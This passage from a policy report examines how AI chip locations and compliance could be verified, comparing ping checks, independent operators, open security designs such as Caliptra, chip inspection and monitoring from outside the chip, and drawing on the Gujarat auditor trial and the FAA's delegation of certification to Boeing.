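Capture is easier to limit by changing who runs the checks. The most thorough recent study of location verification is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip remotely. Its criteria for a good method were that it be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks, the timing method described earlier, met all four.

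To compare inspections with pings, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find. Inspections didn't find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, according to Tavenner's interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on a single doubtful assumption, but the result comes from a model, and nobody has run either method at scale. The interview cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, so even a method that catches a modest fraction would produce many leads.

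CSET thinks policymakers have neglected pings, but it acknowledges their limits. It puts their best-case accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in fibre covers 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a small delay inside the server can make the distance estimate inaccurate. Pings therefore can't reliably tell one data centre from its neighbour. They also can't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia would pass the check. Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation that Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and most of the chips smuggled in 2024 were probably older.

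CSET recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, so that BIS can compare the results before it mandates anything. One body should then know where every chip is meant to be, even after the chip has changed hands several times. CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmark and reporting servers, because a chip maker running them would have a conflict of interest.

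The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, lists company control of the whole process as an advantage and contrasts it with the Clipper chip. Companies would notify the government only after they had confirmed that chips had been diverted. This would reassure customers who fear surveillance, but the government would learn only of cases that a company had investigated and decided to report. Nvidia's arrangement for foreign neoclouds is also run by the company.

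A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the best evidence on how much the choice matters. Gujarat already required its more polluting factories to hire an independent auditor every year, but each factory picked its auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random, over two years. The new system had four parts:

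- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers measured a random sample of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Many auditing firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the rules for paying and checking auditors seem to matter more than choosing honest auditors.

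The trial supports CSET's advice but also shows how it could go wrong. A certified operator that Nvidia chose and paid would be in much the same position as Gujarat's old auditors. A chip law could instead charge makers a fee per exported chip and let BIS assign the operator. BIS could copy the repeat measurements by running its own small set of landmarks and retesting a random sample of chips. At the usual estimate of $25,000 a year per server, 50 landmarks would cost $1.25 million a year. The trial can't show which of its four parts had the most effect, so adopting only the cheapest one would be risky.

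American aviation shows the risk of letting a supplier's own employees do the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing appoint some of its staff to certify parts of its aircraft on the agency's behalf. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the plane's approval. It found that Boeing had greatly increased how far one piece of flight-control software could move the tail, and that key FAA officials had not learned of the change. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees authorised to do this certification work, 39% of those who replied had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

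The case against delegation is weaker than these numbers suggest, because airliners became much safer during the decades the FAA used it. The agency's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Congress kept the system, but in 2020 it gave the FAA more control over who may act on the agency's behalf and made it illegal for companies to interfere with those people.

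Checking a chip's location is far simpler than checking an aircraft, so the cost argument for delegation is much weaker. An outside operator needs servers and a list of where chips belong, and it doesn't need to understand the chip's design. But someone would first have to set one up. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS has no system for accrediting outside auditors, and they think even the $450 million the administration requested for the agency in 2027 would not fully close its resource gap. The maker would also still have the firmware and the certificates, so an independent operator would do little about hold-up.

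### Open designs

Publishing the design of a chip's root of trust would let outsiders examine it, and two projects already publish such designs. OpenTitan, which Google launched in 2019 and the British non-profit lowRISC manages, is a design for a complete security chip that the Taiwanese company Nuvoton has begun to manufacture. Caliptra is a smaller block that chip designers build into their own processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022, and the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group under the Linux Foundation, hosts the code.

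Caliptra's backers include the companies that a governance scheme would most need to regulate. That is a good sign for adoption, since they are unlikely to call their own design infeasible. The design is also free to use, so another maker could adopt it for much less than it would cost to develop its own. Petrie and colleagues also want an open design in their guarantee processor, so that every party to an agreement can audit the code and an owner can compile each update from the published source. Ansari notes that they recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra.

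Publishing a security block's design removes only part of the dependence. A company that builds Caliptra into a chip still decides how it connects to the other components, and still supplies the chip's key, its certificate and the rest of the firmware. The foundry could also make a chip that differs from the published design. A buyer who reads the code therefore learns what the security block should do, but needs another way to confirm that the chip contains it.

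Caliptra's firmware needs the chip maker's signature and can also require the chip owner's, so that a cloud company can refuse an update it doesn't trust. In export control the owner is the suspect, so a regulator would want to hold the key for that second signature itself. Anyone may adapt the design to allow this, but only a chip maker can put the adapted version into an AI chip. If the regulator's key covered only the governance rules, it would create the division of control that Grossman and Hart's argument favours.

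There is little direct evidence that open security hardware has fewer flaws. Open software has a mixed record. The Heartbleed flaw sat in OpenSSL, which protected much of the web's traffic, for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. If Nvidia, AMD and Google all adopt Caliptra, one mistake in it could affect all three, much as Infineon's faulty library affected cards and computers from many makers. But outside researchers would have a better chance of finding that mistake than of finding one in Nvidia's undocumented registers.

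### Checking finished chips

Split manufacturing is meant to make an advanced but untrusted foundry safe to use by giving it only part of the design. The foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted plant, which can be older and cheaper, adds the upper layers that connect them. Without the whole circuit, the foundry in theory can't copy the chip or work out where a hidden change would be useful.

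Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri tested the theory in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (2013). Design software usually places connected parts close together to save wire. The researchers used this pattern to guess which parts the missing wires would join, and got 96% of the connections right. They then showed that deliberately rearranging some connections could mislead an attacker, but such changes tend to make a chip slower or larger, which is a serious drawback for an AI processor. Split manufacturing also protects only against the foundry, not the designer, and TSMC has no trusted partner plant that routinely finishes frontier AI chips.

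Inspection of finished chips has produced better results. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested it on four real chips, made on processes from 90 to 28 nanometres. One team made 40 small changes to the design files, so that the files no longer matched the chips. The other team photographed the chips with an electron microscope and looked for differences. It found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip.

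The inspectors also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small building blocks of a chip. That is about 1 in 3,000, and few enough for a person to check by hand. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. If these made up 8 billion cells, the same error rate would produce about 2.7 million false alarms. Its transistors are also much smaller than those in the test, and the misses came on the smallest process tested. The experiment shows that inspection can work on the kind of chip that might serve as a separate security processor, but inspecting a whole frontier GPU this way is still a research goal.

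Some changes to a chip may not show up in photographs. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, weakened a random number generator by altering only the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without changing any visible shape. Other researchers later found a way to see such changes with an electron microscope, but this method takes extra work on each chip.

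The earlier sampling arithmetic for factory inspections assumed that a test always recognises an altered device. If the test independently misses 7.5% of them, as in the contest, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices falls only from 63% to 60%. But attackers would probably make the same change to every device they alter. If the microscope can't show that change, inspectors will miss all of them however many they sample.

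Destroying 1 device in 1,000 for inspection would use up about 0.1% of output and take laboratory time. The larger obstacle is that inspectors must compare the photographs with the design files, which are among a chip maker's most valuable secrets. Inspection therefore still requires the maker's cooperation, although it can reveal bad faith by the maker or foundry that accreditation couldn't. It also doesn't prevent a supplier from leaving the market.

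### Monitoring from outside the chip

A government can need much less cooperation from the chipmaker if it puts monitoring devices outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists separate monitoring devices attached to AI hardware as one of six largely independent ways to check a country's compliance. Such devices could also monitor older chips, which will not have any new on-chip features.

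| Method | What it observes | What it needs from the chip maker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | A building's or server's electricity use | Nothing | Many kinds of heavy computing look alike |
| Network tap | Data passing between servers | Little or nothing | Encrypted or disguised traffic |
| Chip fingerprinting | Physical quirks of each chip | Little or nothing | Only small tests so far |
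| Sealed case with a second processor | Everything entering or leaving the chip | Changes to the product | No design ready for production |

Electricity use is the easiest to measure. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day, according to a figure Ansari cites, or an average of 150 kilowatts. Meters can detect a load of that size but can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published false-alarm rate. Software that combines power readings with network and processor activity identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, in a test where no one was trying to hide it.

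Software that classifies jobs with 95% accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 job in 100 is a training run of the kind a regulator cares about, and the software classifies both kinds of job correctly 95% of the time. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would flag 95 of the 100 training runs and 495 of the other 9,900 jobs, so only 16% of its alarms would be real. Such alarms could help decide where to send an inspector, but they would not prove a violation.

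A network tap could give stronger evidence. In one family of proposals that Ansari reviews, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and a verifier repeats a few segments to check that they lead from one copy to the next. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested repeating the segments on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Shavit's version saves the copies through the chip's firmware, so it still depends on the chipmaker. A tap that recorded the traffic between servers might replace some of the firmware's role if the owner couldn't route data around it. Nobody has shown this working on a frontier training run, and the neutral cluster would probably use the same maker's chips.

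For location checks, the maker's secret key is the hardest part to replace. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* both propose recognising each GPU by its physical quirks instead of its key. Tee and Happel's method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests. Identifying millions of chips would be harder, because an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would misidentify 100 chips in every million. Fingerprints may also drift as chips age or run hotter. If the method works at scale, it would remove the need for the maker's certificates in location checks, which an outside operator alone cannot do.

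The sealed case, the guarantee processor described earlier, would give a government the most control. Petrie and his co-authors began a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor, though they did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. The low price suggests that cost won't prevent the idea from being built. The difficult parts are making the case resist tampering by a state's laboratory and adding fuses that disable an opened chip, since only the chip's designer can add them.
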